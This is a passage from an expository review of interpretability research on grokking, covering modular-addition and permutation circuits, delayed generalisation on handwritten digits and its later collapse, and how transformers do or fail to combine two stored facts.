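McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers that share a remainder.

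Because 113 is prime, it has no such exact groups, but a wave creates approximate ones. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle. A unit tuned to 17 at that frequency responds most strongly to 17, a little less to 9 and 25, then to 1 and 33, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. A unit at another frequency picks out a different set around 17, and the network finds the answer where the sets overlap.

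They also proved that, if the frequencies are random, the number a network needs for this grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the correct answer a score that beats every other by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. In trained networks of both kinds, and in simpler ones without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

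Other evidence came from the individual units. McCracken and colleagues fitted the input of each first-layer unit with the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*, with no product terms. The fit was close in networks with and without attention, across many training settings, and replacing the units with their fits usually preserved accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had described most of these units with formulas that included product terms.

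Two procedures can follow the same template and still differ in their steps. McCracken and colleagues illustrate this with a search algorithm that programmers can implement using different data structures. Their result explains why such different-looking networks use so few frequencies, and it is consistent with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured.

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that networks with normal attention do not use the Clock. If a unit's input is cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ), with the same shift φ for both numbers, it depends on *a* and *b* only through their midpoint, as in the first step of the Pizza. They proved that a group of such units represents the inputs as a flat disc, whereas units with unrelated shifts represent them as a torus, the surface of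 a ring. A true Clock would produce a circle, which their assumptions rule out.

They then downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. For the groups of units they examined, both networks gave nearly identical discs, with two directions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, with or without attention, units responded most strongly to pairs in which *a* and *b* were close together on the circle. The clear exception was a network without attention that received the two input vectors side by side instead of added together, and it formed a torus.

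This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share their first step, but weaker evidence that they are the same throughout. Some units in the networks with normal attention also carried a term that depends directly on *a* + *b*, which a midpoint alone does not supply. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two measurements from the earlier study and found that the kinds overlapped and neither measurement classified every network correctly, although gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the kinds on average. The researchers suggest that both measurements reflect how far apart the two shifts are in a network's units. If so, networks vary by degree between a pure Pizza and something more like a Clock, and the sharp boundary is partly a result of where researchers set the cutoff.

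### Multiplying permutations

A similar disagreement arose over a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and doing one after another gives another permutation. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group under this operation, as do the numbers modulo 113 under addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn one general algorithm for all such group operations, and that the Clock is a special case of it.

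Their algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, these can be rotation matrices. The network stores the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and compares the result with the matrix of each possible answer. A group has several basic representations, and a network may use any selection of them. For permutations of five objects, the simplest useful one records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices.

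The evidence was similar to that for the Clock. In the main network Chughtai and colleagues studied, these two representations accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest did not hurt performance. The network learned the even-or-odd representation around step 250 and the standard one only around step 50,000. Removing the part of the hidden layer that held the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found signs of the algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups, though the representations a network used varied with the random seed.

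It was less clear how the ReLU units multiplied the matrices. Among the units assigned to the standard representation, the product matrix accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance. The two input matrices accounted for most of the rest, and 12 per cent fitted none of the three. Removing this 12 per cent did not affect performance, so Chughtai and colleagues took it to be a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer.

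Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every unit's inputs took only a few distinct values. Permutations that shared a value formed a coset of some subgroup, for example all the permutations that send object 1 to the same place.

Their circuit can combine permutations without multiplying matrices. For example, the combined permutation sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when the first permutation sends object 1 to the place that the second sends to place 5. To help check whether these two places match, a unit gives each of the five places a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the number for one place from the number for the other. The result is zero exactly when the places match. A ReLU unit also outputs zero when the result is negative, so a partner unit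 with the signs reversed covers those cases. The 25 combinations of object and place together identify any of the 120 permutations. Other units track whether the permutations are even or odd.

Both descriptions fit much of the same evidence because the standard representation contains the information about cosets. Its matrices can be pictured as moving the corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron onto one another, with each corner standing for one of the five objects. Knowing where a permutation sends object 1 is the same as knowing its coset, and any quantity that depends only on this destination is, apart from a constant, a combination of the entries of the permutation's matrix. A network that used only cosets would therefore appear to contain the standard representation. Removing the matrix of the product would also remove the information about where the combined permutation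 sends object 1, so performance would collapse under either account. Chughtai and colleagues' tests identified the information the network needed, but could not show that it got this information by multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues were cautious in their conclusion. Two careful teams had explained the same kind of network differently, even though the task was simple and mathematicians understand it completely, and finding out why took extensive work.

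### Explanations that yield proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, sought an account covering both descriptions. They call their circuit ρ-set, after ρ, the usual symbol for a representation. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves, like the five corners above. It contains both the matrices and the cosets.

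They also tested the explanation with a compact proof. Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. If the explanation misses something important, the proof should fail or give a poor guarantee.

Suppose a modular addition network's logits were exactly the sum of five equally strong cosines. They would then depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*, so one could check the 112 ways an answer can be wrong instead of all 12,769 input pairs. The correct answer would score 5 and every wrong answer at most 2.6, a lead of at least 2.4. The correct answer would therefore stay ahead even if the real logits differed from the formula, as long as every difference was below 1.2. One would still have to prove that limit from the weights, without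 running the network on all its inputs.

A proof has to allow for the worst case, so a good average fit isn't enough. A formula that accounts for 95 per cent of the variance might still be badly wrong on a few inputs. The proof also has to cover every step between input and output, including the ReLU layer, where the earlier explanations of both tasks were least certain. It even has to bound noise that researchers could set aside as harmless in an ablation study.

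Wu and colleagues designed and ran such proofs for networks trained on group operations. A strong guarantee would show that an explanation captures enough of a network's structure to account for its accuracy, though a different explanation might support an equally strong guarantee. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret because it may result from loose estimates in the proof even when the explanation is correct. The method also needs an exact definition of the right answer for every input.

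## Handwritten digits: a delayed jump produced by the training recipe

No formula gives the right label for every image of a handwritten digit, so the exact checks used for arithmetic do not work here. A network trained on digits can still show a late jump in held-out accuracy much like the one in modular addition. A later analysis traced this jump largely to an unusual training recipe.

### How to delay generalisation

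MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking by training a network on only 1,000 of these images and enlarging its initial weights. The network fitted its training images early, but its accuracy on held-out images stayed low for a long time before rising.

In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by 6 multiplies the outputs by 6³ = 216. Training therefore starts from essentially random outputs that are large compared with the targets, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The network can fit the 1,000 training images with comparatively small changes to its weights, but these changes leave its outputs on other images mostly random.

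Liu and colleagues attributed the delay to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. The training loss is shaped like an L when plotted against the norm, because any norm above a certain size allows a good fit. The held-out loss is shaped like a U and is low only at intermediate norms. A network that starts with a very large norm fits its training images while the norm is still large, and weight decay then slowly reduces it towards the range where the held-out loss is low. If this explanation is right, stronger weight decay should shorten the delay, and controlling the norm directly should make it possible to remove the delay. Liu and colleagues eliminated grokking on algorithmic tasks by controlling the norm in this way.

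Later runs suggest that the weight norm is only part of the explanation. One reproduction of the digit experiment enlarged the weights sixfold and trained for a million steps. At its settings, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 18 per cent in that time, so any larger fall had to come from the gradients. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) saw the late jump without weight decay, while the norm kept growing.

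Liu and colleagues called their set-up "a bit artificial". They also noted that MNIST's raw pixels already represent the digits almost well enough to tell them apart. A digit network therefore has much less to learn than an addition network, which has to learn to arrange its arbitrary symbols in circles.

### Separating the representation from the readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the digit experiment to find out what changes inside the network. They divided the network into an encoder, which turns an image into 200 activations, and a readout, the last linear layer, which turns these activations into a score for each of the ten digits. At many points in training, they froze the encoder and fitted a new readout, called a linear probe, to the same training images, with strong weight decay to discourage memorising. If the probe does better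 than the network on held-out images, the encoder holds useful information that the network's own readout is not using.

They also measured how well the encoder separates the digits, using the critical dimension. This is roughly the number of randomly chosen directions onto which the 200 activations must be projected for a flat boundary to have an even chance of separating the images of two digits. A lower value means the encoder separates the digits more robustly.

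The digit network showed two of the four warning signs that Chou and colleagues defined. Before the jump, the gap between its training and held-out accuracy was much larger than the probe's, which suggests that the readout had overfitted. Over the same period, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the encoder worse. The other two signs appeared in an image classifier that the researchers trained with some deliberately wrong labels. Its probe clearly beat the network, and its readout's updates followed a known false signal more closely than the true labels.

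After its jump, the digit network classified only about 80 per cent of held-out images correctly. According to Chou and colleagues, a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, easily gets close to 98 per cent on the same task. When they trained the network with normal-sized initial weights and more images, the delayed jump and the warning signs disappeared. They concluded that the late rise came from a badly adjusted readout on top of a deteriorating encoder, not from real improvement in the representation.

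In modular addition, by contrast, the critical dimension fell throughout training, including the long stretch in which held-out accuracy barely moved. Chou and colleagues found the same pattern when networks learned to combine permutations or to compute the parity of three bits hidden among forty. Depending on the task and architecture, between 5 and 50 per cent of the total fall, measured on held-out inputs, came before held-out accuracy began to rise. This agrees with the earlier finding that the circuit for modular addition forms before accuracy jumps. The readout adapted to the training examples faster than the encoder improved, so the encoder's progress did not show in held-out accuracy.

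### How strong the evidence is

The comparison with 98 per cent may be unfair, because Chou and colleagues do not say how many images they used to train the support vector machine. If they used all 60,000, part of the gap comes from the amount of data. Prakash and Martin (2026) provide a better comparison in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They originally enlarged the weights of their digit network by a factor of eight. When they used a factor of four instead, held-out accuracy averaged 88.8 per cent in the period after the jump. A thousand training images therefore seem to be enough for nearly 90 per cent accuracy, and the recipe probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

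The control run leaves more doubt because it changed three things, any of which might have removed the delay. It used weights of normal size instead of six times normal, 10,000 images instead of 1,000, and 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200,000. It also stopped after 50,000 steps, compared with a million in the original run, so it could not have shown a later change. Training with normal weights on the original 1,000 images for the full million steps would isolate the effect of the weights' size.

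The overfitting sign is also indirect. A probe with strong weight decay may have a smaller gap only because it fits the training images less well. The probe's held-out accuracy is more informative because it shows how much usable information the encoder held before the jump. Exactly when the jump began is unclear too. Chou and colleagues generally date it from when held-out accuracy passes 5 per cent of its eventual maximum, but guessing among ten digits already exceeds that threshold.

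The fall in probe accuracy is harder to reconcile with a long, hidden improvement in the encoder before the late jump. If the encoder had been improving, probe accuracy should have risen during the plateau, just as the critical dimension improved in modular addition.

### A jump that is neither the rule nor a shortcut

Strictly speaking, the digit network has a correlated solution before its jump, since it is right on its 1,000 training images and often wrong elsewhere. Unlike the star-and-moon network, it does badly on new pictures of the same kind, which makes its solution easier to detect than a shortcut. Its readout has adapted to accidental details of the training images, so there is no single feature, like position, that a tester could reverse to create conflict inputs.

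A badly adjusted readout is better treated as a third explanation for a jump, because held-out accuracy can rise when an obstacle disappears, even if the network has learned no new rule, right or wrong. Memorised answers were such an obstacle in modular addition, but the network had built a new circuit before they disappeared. In the digit network, much of the useful information was in the pixels from the start, and early training made it harder to read.

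A researcher can test for this by fitting a new readout to a checkpoint from before the jump. If that readout comes close to the network's final accuracy, the network already contained the information before the jump.

The same test cannot distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut. Suppose each digit class had its own colour in both the training and held-out images. If a network learned only the colours, its encoder would still separate the classes perfectly, and its readout would make good use of that separation. The probe's results would agree with the network's, and the critical dimension would be low. Checking for a false signal would help only if the researcher already suspected colour and measured it.

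The analysis can also miss things because it probes only the last hidden layer, which is the second of two in the digit network. If that layer scrambled some information, the probe's accuracy would fall even though the first layer still held it. Prakash and Martin found signs that the layers develop at different rates. Before the jump, the statistics of the first layer's weights were still close to those of random numbers, while the second layer's weights already had clear structure. Chou and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work. A probe on each layer at each checkpoint would show where the information was lost and where it returned.

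Analyzing the last layer also reveals little about how the earlier layers produced its activations. Chou and colleagues found that transformers and simpler networks learned to separate the answers in geometrically different ways on the same arithmetic tasks, which suggests that they may use different mechanisms but does not identify those mechanisms.

### Generalisation that collapses later

A network that generalises late may later lose that ability. In their first study, Prakash and Martin trained a digit network on 1,000 images for ten million steps without weight decay. Held-out accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent, while training accuracy remained perfect. They named this collapse anti-grokking. In their 2026 paper, they also found it in addition modulo 113, where average held-out accuracy fell from 97 to 68 per cent. The paper's abstract overstates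 these falls by describing them as a return to chance, which is 10 per cent for digits and less than 1 per cent for this addition task.

In the ungrokking experiments, networks lost the general solution after researchers removed part of the training data, whereas here the data stayed the same. A few weights in the digit network had become extremely large, with one in the first layer reaching −14.78. The image pattern that layer responded to most strongly had also changed, from a smooth ring at peak accuracy to something like a figure 8. Prakash and Martin take this as a sign that the network had begun to memorise particular training images.

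The addition network shows more precisely what can survive such a collapse. In the run that Prakash and Martin analysed in detail, the vectors for the input numbers relied on the same three frequencies at every stage, but the share of the vectors' energy in those frequencies was 28 per cent before the jump, 89 per cent at peak accuracy and 12 per cent after the collapse. In the logits averaged over all input pairs, however, the three frequencies were stronger after the collapse than at the peak, and the correct answer still had the highest average score. Part of the general solution apparently still functioned, but other contributions outweighed it on many individual pairs. A progress measure that tracked only these frequencies in the logits could therefore have failed to detect the fall in accuracy to 60 per cent.

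The training recipe produced the delay, and it may have produced the collapse too. With a small amount of weight decay, the digit network's accuracy dropped only slightly after its peak and then held steady. Martin also wrote WeightWatcher, the software that the two papers recommend for detecting the collapse. That is a reason to be cautious about their claim that it outperforms other diagnostics, but it has little bearing on the accuracy curves.

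### Measurements taken at the jump

Even if accuracy holds, the network's internal structure may still be changing when the jump occurs. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, trained small networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 and tracked the effective rank of the vectors for the input numbers. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the vectors use, and researchers often take a low value as a sign of a simple solution.

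Truong dated the jump to the first step at which median held-out accuracy reached 90 per cent. In the networks that generalised fastest on addition, effective rank was about 50 at that step and fell to about 7 with further training. Across the settings in which the rank fell, its value at the jump was typically three to five times its later value. The fall took at least 10,000 more steps, about as many as the network had needed to reach the jump. In a transformer, the value at the jump was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the later value.

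Measuring at a single checkpoint can also miss a difference between networks. Truong fixed the weight norm during training and compared several levels. For two neighbouring levels, the effective ranks were 46 and 48 at the jump, which would suggest equally complex solutions, but about 42 and about 12 after long training. The network that ended near 42 never quite reached perfect accuracy.

The size of the error depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard average and spread, 87 per cent of the fall in rank had occurred by the time of the jump. When Truong added layer normalisation and changed nothing else, the figure dropped to 25 per cent, though this comparison used few seeds. Truong also cites a measure of Fourier structure in modular addition that reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before the jump. Measurements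 taken at the jump can therefore include one property that has already settled and another that is still changing.

Truong does not identify any published study that drew a wrong conclusion in this way, and did not test handwritten digits. A longer run also does not guarantee that the measured value is final. In some of the addition networks, the effective rank levelled off at about 22 after the jump, then much later fell to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. A researcher who stopped at the first plateau would have overestimated the final rank more than fivefold.

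## Two-step questions about facts: real and fake grokking

A network that has stored many facts may still fail to answer a question that requires combining two of them. Suppose it has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", it has to find Michelle and then her birth year, without writing out her name in between. Researchers call this two-hop composition, and Michelle, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity. The intended rule is to look up the bridge entity and then the requested fact about it. This rule should work for any two linked facts the network has learned.

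Networks can grok this task much as they grok modular addition, but networks with similar accuracy curves have learned very different amounts of the rule, and one showed no sign of finding the bridge.

### Facts seen in combination and facts seen alone

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The relations are similar to "wife" or "birth year" in real facts. Each entity has 20 of them, and each one links it to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. Because the links are random, the network can't work out one fact from the others and has to store them all.

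The training data included every fact on its own. They also included two-step questions, which the researchers built from only 95 per cent of the facts, the combined facts. The other 2,000, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. The main run had 273,600 two-step training questions, about 38 per cent of those the combined facts allow, or 7.2 for each combined fact.

Unseen pairings of combined facts measure ordinary held-out accuracy. Questions that need two isolated facts are an out-of-distribution test. They also serve as conflict inputs, because the intended rule answers them correctly, while a network that has memorised answers or can only combine facts it has practised combining gets them wrong.

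The network fitted its training data by about step 14,000. Until then, its accuracy on unseen pairings of combined facts never exceeded 9.2 per cent. After roughly 50 times as much training, that accuracy was almost perfect. On pairs of isolated facts, it had no success even after 2 million steps. Larger networks needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

The delay depended on how many two-step questions the network saw for each combined fact. With 18 per fact, about 95 per cent of the possible pairings, accuracy on unseen pairings reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting its training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the late jump to circuit efficiency, as in modular addition. In the main run, memorising would mean storing about 314,000 answers, whereas doing two lookups requires storing at most two copies of the 40,000 facts.

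### Why the network needs two copies of a fact

The input has three symbols: a person, a first relation and a second relation. At every layer, the transformer computes separate activations for each symbol, using only that symbol and the ones before it. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to trace the computation through these activations.

The circuit they found divides at layer 5. The layers below it look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the activations at the symbol for "wife" represent Michelle. These lower layers leave the symbol for "birth year" largely unprocessed. The layers above then use both to look up Michelle's birth year.

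When the network had just fitted its training data, the bridge was already readable at layer 5, but replacing it barely changed the answer. Replacing it had a larger effect as held-out accuracy rose. The network had apparently been recalling memorised answers, and the late improvement came when the upper layers learned to use the bridge.

This circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. The upper layers have their own weights and can't use facts stored lower down, so any fact they look up must be stored a second time. The lower copy is enough to answer a single-fact question. Training pushes a fact into the upper layers only when it is the second fact in a two-step question, which isolated facts never are during training. Wang and colleagues confirmed that on questions about isolated facts, layer 5 still held the correct bridge and the second relation. The second lookup failed because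 the upper layers didn't contain the fact.

A different task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger. Accuracy again rose late, but this time the network also succeeded with isolated facts. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the lower layers can do both at once with a single copy of each fact, leaving only the comparison to the upper layers. The two networks had the same design and similarly late jumps in accuracy, but the comparison network learned much more of its intended rule.

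### The first step generalises and the second does not

If the upper layers lack a copy of isolated facts, such a fact should still work as the first step of a question. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested each position separately. Their network first learned to answer questions that paired combined facts in unseen ways. Much later, it learned to answer questions that began with an isolated fact and ended with a combined one, but it never learned to answer questions that ended with an isolated fact.

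A stricter experiment gave the same result. Ye and colleagues removed some combined facts from the second position in all training questions but left them in the first. The network then failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts in the second position, so it had not learned a second step that applied to facts in general.

The first step transfers because a transformer processes its input from left to right. At "wife" in "Barack, wife, birth year", the input so far is the same as in the single-fact question "Barack, wife", so the network computes the same activations. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first step. Ye and colleagues call the success "illusory" for this reason. That seems too harsh, since the network does look up the right entity and goes on to give the right answer. But the success was fragile, appearing when 20 per cent of the facts were isolated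 but not when half were.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same asymmetry and then intervened on its supposed cause. They continued training only the upper layers of a trained network on isolated facts, supplied as activations instead of input symbols, without adding any two-step questions. Accuracy on questions that ended with an isolated fact improved substantially. This is stronger evidence than a reading of the activations, because supplying what was supposedly missing largely removed the failure.

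Another remedy is to make the upper and lower layers share their weights, so that one copy of a fact serves both lookups. When Wang and colleagues did this, their network began to answer questions about pairs of isolated facts, although much later than it answered the other questions. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues passed the input through the same four layers several times. With one pass, the network failed completely on isolated facts. With two passes, it took about 7,000 rounds through the training data to learn to combine them, and with four it took about 2,000. The network first memorised its training questions, then learned to pair combined facts, and finally learned to pair isolated ones.

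### A run that looked like grokking

Shared layers seem to remove the obstacle to learning the whole rule. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a late jump in networks with shared layers shows that they have learned this rule. They used the same invented world with 18 two-step questions per combined fact, and counted the bridge as found if the logit lens showed the correct entity in the network's intermediate layers.

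The experiments used three versions of the training data. In the natural version, isolated facts appeared only on their own. The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to find the bridge consistently in questions about isolated facts, but its answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

In another version, the researchers added two-step questions that paired an isolated fact with a combined one. Isolated facts appeared in both the first and second positions. No added question paired two isolated facts, so the test questions stayed unseen. By step 300,000, the network found the correct bridge in every test question it answered correctly. He and colleagues conclude that slow grokking and fast learning from fuller data lead to the same mechanism. However, the fuller data also made the test easier, because the network had now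 seen the "isolated" facts in two-step questions and only had to pair them in new ways.

The remaining version added isolated facts in the second position only. Accuracy on pairs of isolated facts again rose long after the network had fitted its training data and ended at a level comparable to the other runs. The network had grokked by its accuracy curve, but the logit lens did not show the correct bridge on the way to its answers. He and colleagues call this network "fake grokked".

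### New facts as a test

He and colleagues also compared how well the networks could use facts they had never seen. They created 2,000 new facts by giving existing entities relations they had lacked. They then trained each network further on the new facts, each shown on its own, along with 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions those old facts could answer. A network that had learned a general procedure should be able to use a new fact in either step of a two-step question as soon as it has stored the fact.

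| Isolated facts in two-step training questions | Pairs two isolated facts | Bridge readable | Uses a new fact first | Uses a new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, after about 1,000,000 steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both positions | Yes, by about step 300,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second position only | Yes, late | No | No | No |

The two networks with a readable bridge could almost immediately use a new fact as the first step. The fake-grokked network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

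None of the networks could use a new fact as the second step without much more training or more data. Networks with the circuit often found the correct bridge but still gave the wrong answer. The layers share their weights, so a missing second copy of the fact can't be the whole explanation here.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, show one way this can happen. Their network runs the same layers twice, and the second pass receives the bridge from the first in the form it would have as an input symbol. This network answered nearly all questions about entities that had never served as a bridge in training. When the second pass received the raw activations instead, the network still identified the correct bridge in at least 99.9 per cent of these questions, but its accuracy in answering them fell to about 2 per cent because the second lookup could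 not use the bridge in that form. It is uncertain whether this also explains the failure with new facts, because He and colleagues used a different network and did not test this explanation.

### Did the network really skip the bridge?

The label "fake" rests partly on the logit lens, which can be misleading. Ye and colleagues found that it showed the correct bridge for 92 per cent of combined facts while their network was still only memorising. It can also miss a bridge that the network stores in another format.

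The training data give a reason to suspect that the network in the second-position version represented Michelle in a form that the logit lens cannot decode. During training, that network saw the first fact of each test question, such as who Barack's wife is, only in isolation. If it had ignored that fact and used only the second relation, it would usually have had several isolated facts to choose from, since each relation has ten on average. Also using the first relation would have narrowed the choice but often left more than one candidate. To match the accuracy of the other networks, it must have used the stored fact about Barack's wife in some way.

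In that case the network would have computed the intended function on its training world by an unusual mechanism, but the test with new facts shows that the difference matters. Learning a new single fact trains a network to produce the bridge in readable form at the first relation. If the second step had used that form, the new fact should have worked as a first step immediately, as it did in the other networks. It didn't, which suggests that the second step depended on something else. This evidence doesn't rely on the logit lens.

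Ye and colleagues' patching method could help settle the question. They take the activations that should represent the bridge in one question and insert them into another question with a different second relation. If the inserted activations represent Michelle and the second question asks for a birthplace, the answer should change to Michelle's birthplace. This shows how the rest of the network uses the activations, even if a person can't interpret them. Applying the method at every layer of the fake-grokked network might reveal a hidden bridge. Finding none would strengthen the case for a shortcut.

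Kohli and colleagues used patching to find a shortcut that they could not see from accuracy alone. Their networks had trained on chains of up to 40 facts and seemed to answer questions with chains of 80. When the researchers replaced activations one at a time in a 60-step question, only the last few relations had much effect. Chains that reach the same entity and then follow the same relations stay together, so the last few relations often determined the answer almost regardless of where the chain began. The researchers removed the shortcut by rebuilding the data so that no relation led from two different entities to the same one.

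He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search widely for data that produce fake grokking, because each run can take more than a million steps. Their result shows that a late jump can occur without the expected circuit, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a standard transformer without shared layers to combine isolated facts. They repeated each individual fact in training with a placeholder symbol in front, which moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step. In a small world of 200 entities, accuracy on pairs of isolated facts eventually became perfect. When they used this format only for the isolated facts, the network failed, so the position alone was not enough. The explanation by Wang and colleagues doesn't clearly predict this success, since the lower layers could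 answer the extra questions too. Venuto and Venuto inferred from accuracy that the network had transferred its two-step procedure, but they did not check whether it used the bridge. That check would be worth making because He and colleagues also trained the network on isolated facts in the second position and got a fake-grokked network.

### The identity bridge

A network can also answer two-step questions without training on any. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained transformers on single facts and on repeating the name of each bridge entity, so that the correct answer to "Michelle" was "Michelle". They call this exercise the identity bridge. In the simplest version of their task, it raised accuracy on two-step questions to nearly 100 per cent.

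The identity bridge was meant to link Michelle as an answer to Michelle as an input, which ordinary training on single facts does not require. Lin and colleagues studied its effect in a simplified network that adds up a set of scores from each input symbol. They proved that, although such a network can't perform one lookup and then another, it answers the simplest two-step questions correctly when trained with the identity bridge and fails without it.

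The network succeeds by linking the subject directly to the answer. During training, "Michelle" comes to support both "Michelle" and "1964" as outputs, and "Barack" comes to support "Michelle". Gradient descent favours compact weights that reuse the same structure, so "Barack" also gains some support for "1964". The relation symbols then make the network answer with a year rather than a person.

This shortcut gives the right answer as long as each person leads to only one year. If the data also include Barack's mother, "Barack" supports two birth years. The symbol for "wife" adds the same scores whoever the husband is, so it can't pick out the right year. Questions about the wife and the mother are therefore conflict inputs for the shortcut and the intended rule.

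Accuracy did fall as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine. It fell in both standard transformers and the simplified network, which the researchers take as a sign that both use the shortcut. This is suggestive, but a network that performed two real lookups might also be less accurate with more relations. Stronger regularisation restored much of the accuracy. It also brought the activations for "Barack's wife" closer to those for "Michelle", as one would expect if the network had moved towards a real lookup.

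Venuto and Venuto tried an adapted identity bridge in their world, where 20 relations could occur in either position. Without two-step training questions, accuracy stayed at zero. This fits the shortcut explanation, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained language models. They trained the models further on single facts and then left the first relation out of the question, as in "the novel was born in the city of". The models assigned a higher probability than before to the birthplace of the novel's author. The increase was larger for questions the models had learned to answer than for those they still got wrong. This could reflect a direct link from novel to city. But because "born" applies to people, a model might also take the sentence to be about the author and still look up the bridge.

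### How much of the rule each network had learned

The standard transformer in the experiments by Wang and colleagues had learned less of the rule than one would infer from its accuracy. Ye and colleagues found that a network of this kind can eventually use any fact in the first step of a question, but can use a fact in the second step only if it was trained on questions that use it there. In this world, the network can still answer about 95 per cent of all possible two-step questions. It would therefore score about 95 per cent on a random sample of them, and a researcher could mistake its systematic failure on the rest for ordinary error.

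The shared-layer network that grokked on the natural data had learned the rule for all the facts in its original world, including those it had never combined. It had not learned a procedure for any fact it stored later, because new facts worked only as the first step of a question. One could object that the network has the rule but failed to store the new facts in a usable form. These explanations are hard to separate in these networks because the same weights hold the facts and carry out the lookup.

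The fake-grokked network answered correctly in the same world but failed when either step used a new fact. It had learned the function for the facts it trained on, probably by a mechanism more closely tied to those facts. The simplified network with an identity bridge had learned no second step, and its answers matched the rule only where the subject and the answer type determined the result.

A network that has learned to combine facts in general can later lose the ability. In most of these experiments, the networks trained only on the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained one of their two-pass networks on every token, accuracy on questions with unfamiliar bridges peaked at 78 per cent on average and fell to 49 per cent by the end, although the network still recalled both facts. Inserting the correct bridge raised the final accuracy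 by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss came from the second step.

Evidence from larger models suggests that this kind of composition develops late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes language models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt listed three people's birth years, then matched each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of a person in the second group, which required combining two statements, and they had to answer directly, without first naming the intermediate person. None reliably did better than guessing among the three years, although the largest runs showed the first signs of improvement.

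## Tracking permutations: models that learn parity first

A two-step factual question requires one intermediate result, but following a chess game or the value of a variable in a program can require dozens, because each change acts on the result of the last. Researchers call this state tracking. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied it by training language models to combine long series of permutations, or rearrangements of objects. Some of the models learned in two stages, and what they learned in the first was not enough to determine the exact order of the objects.

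### Reordering three objects

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four moves.

| Move | Order afterwards | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC | Odd |
| Bring the last to the front | CBA | Odd |
| Swap the last two | CAB | Even |
| Swap the first two | ACB | Odd |

Parity is whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. Moving the last object to the front has the same effect as two swaps, so it leaves parity unchanged. Each order has the same parity however the objects reached it. ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while ACB, BAC and CBA are odd.

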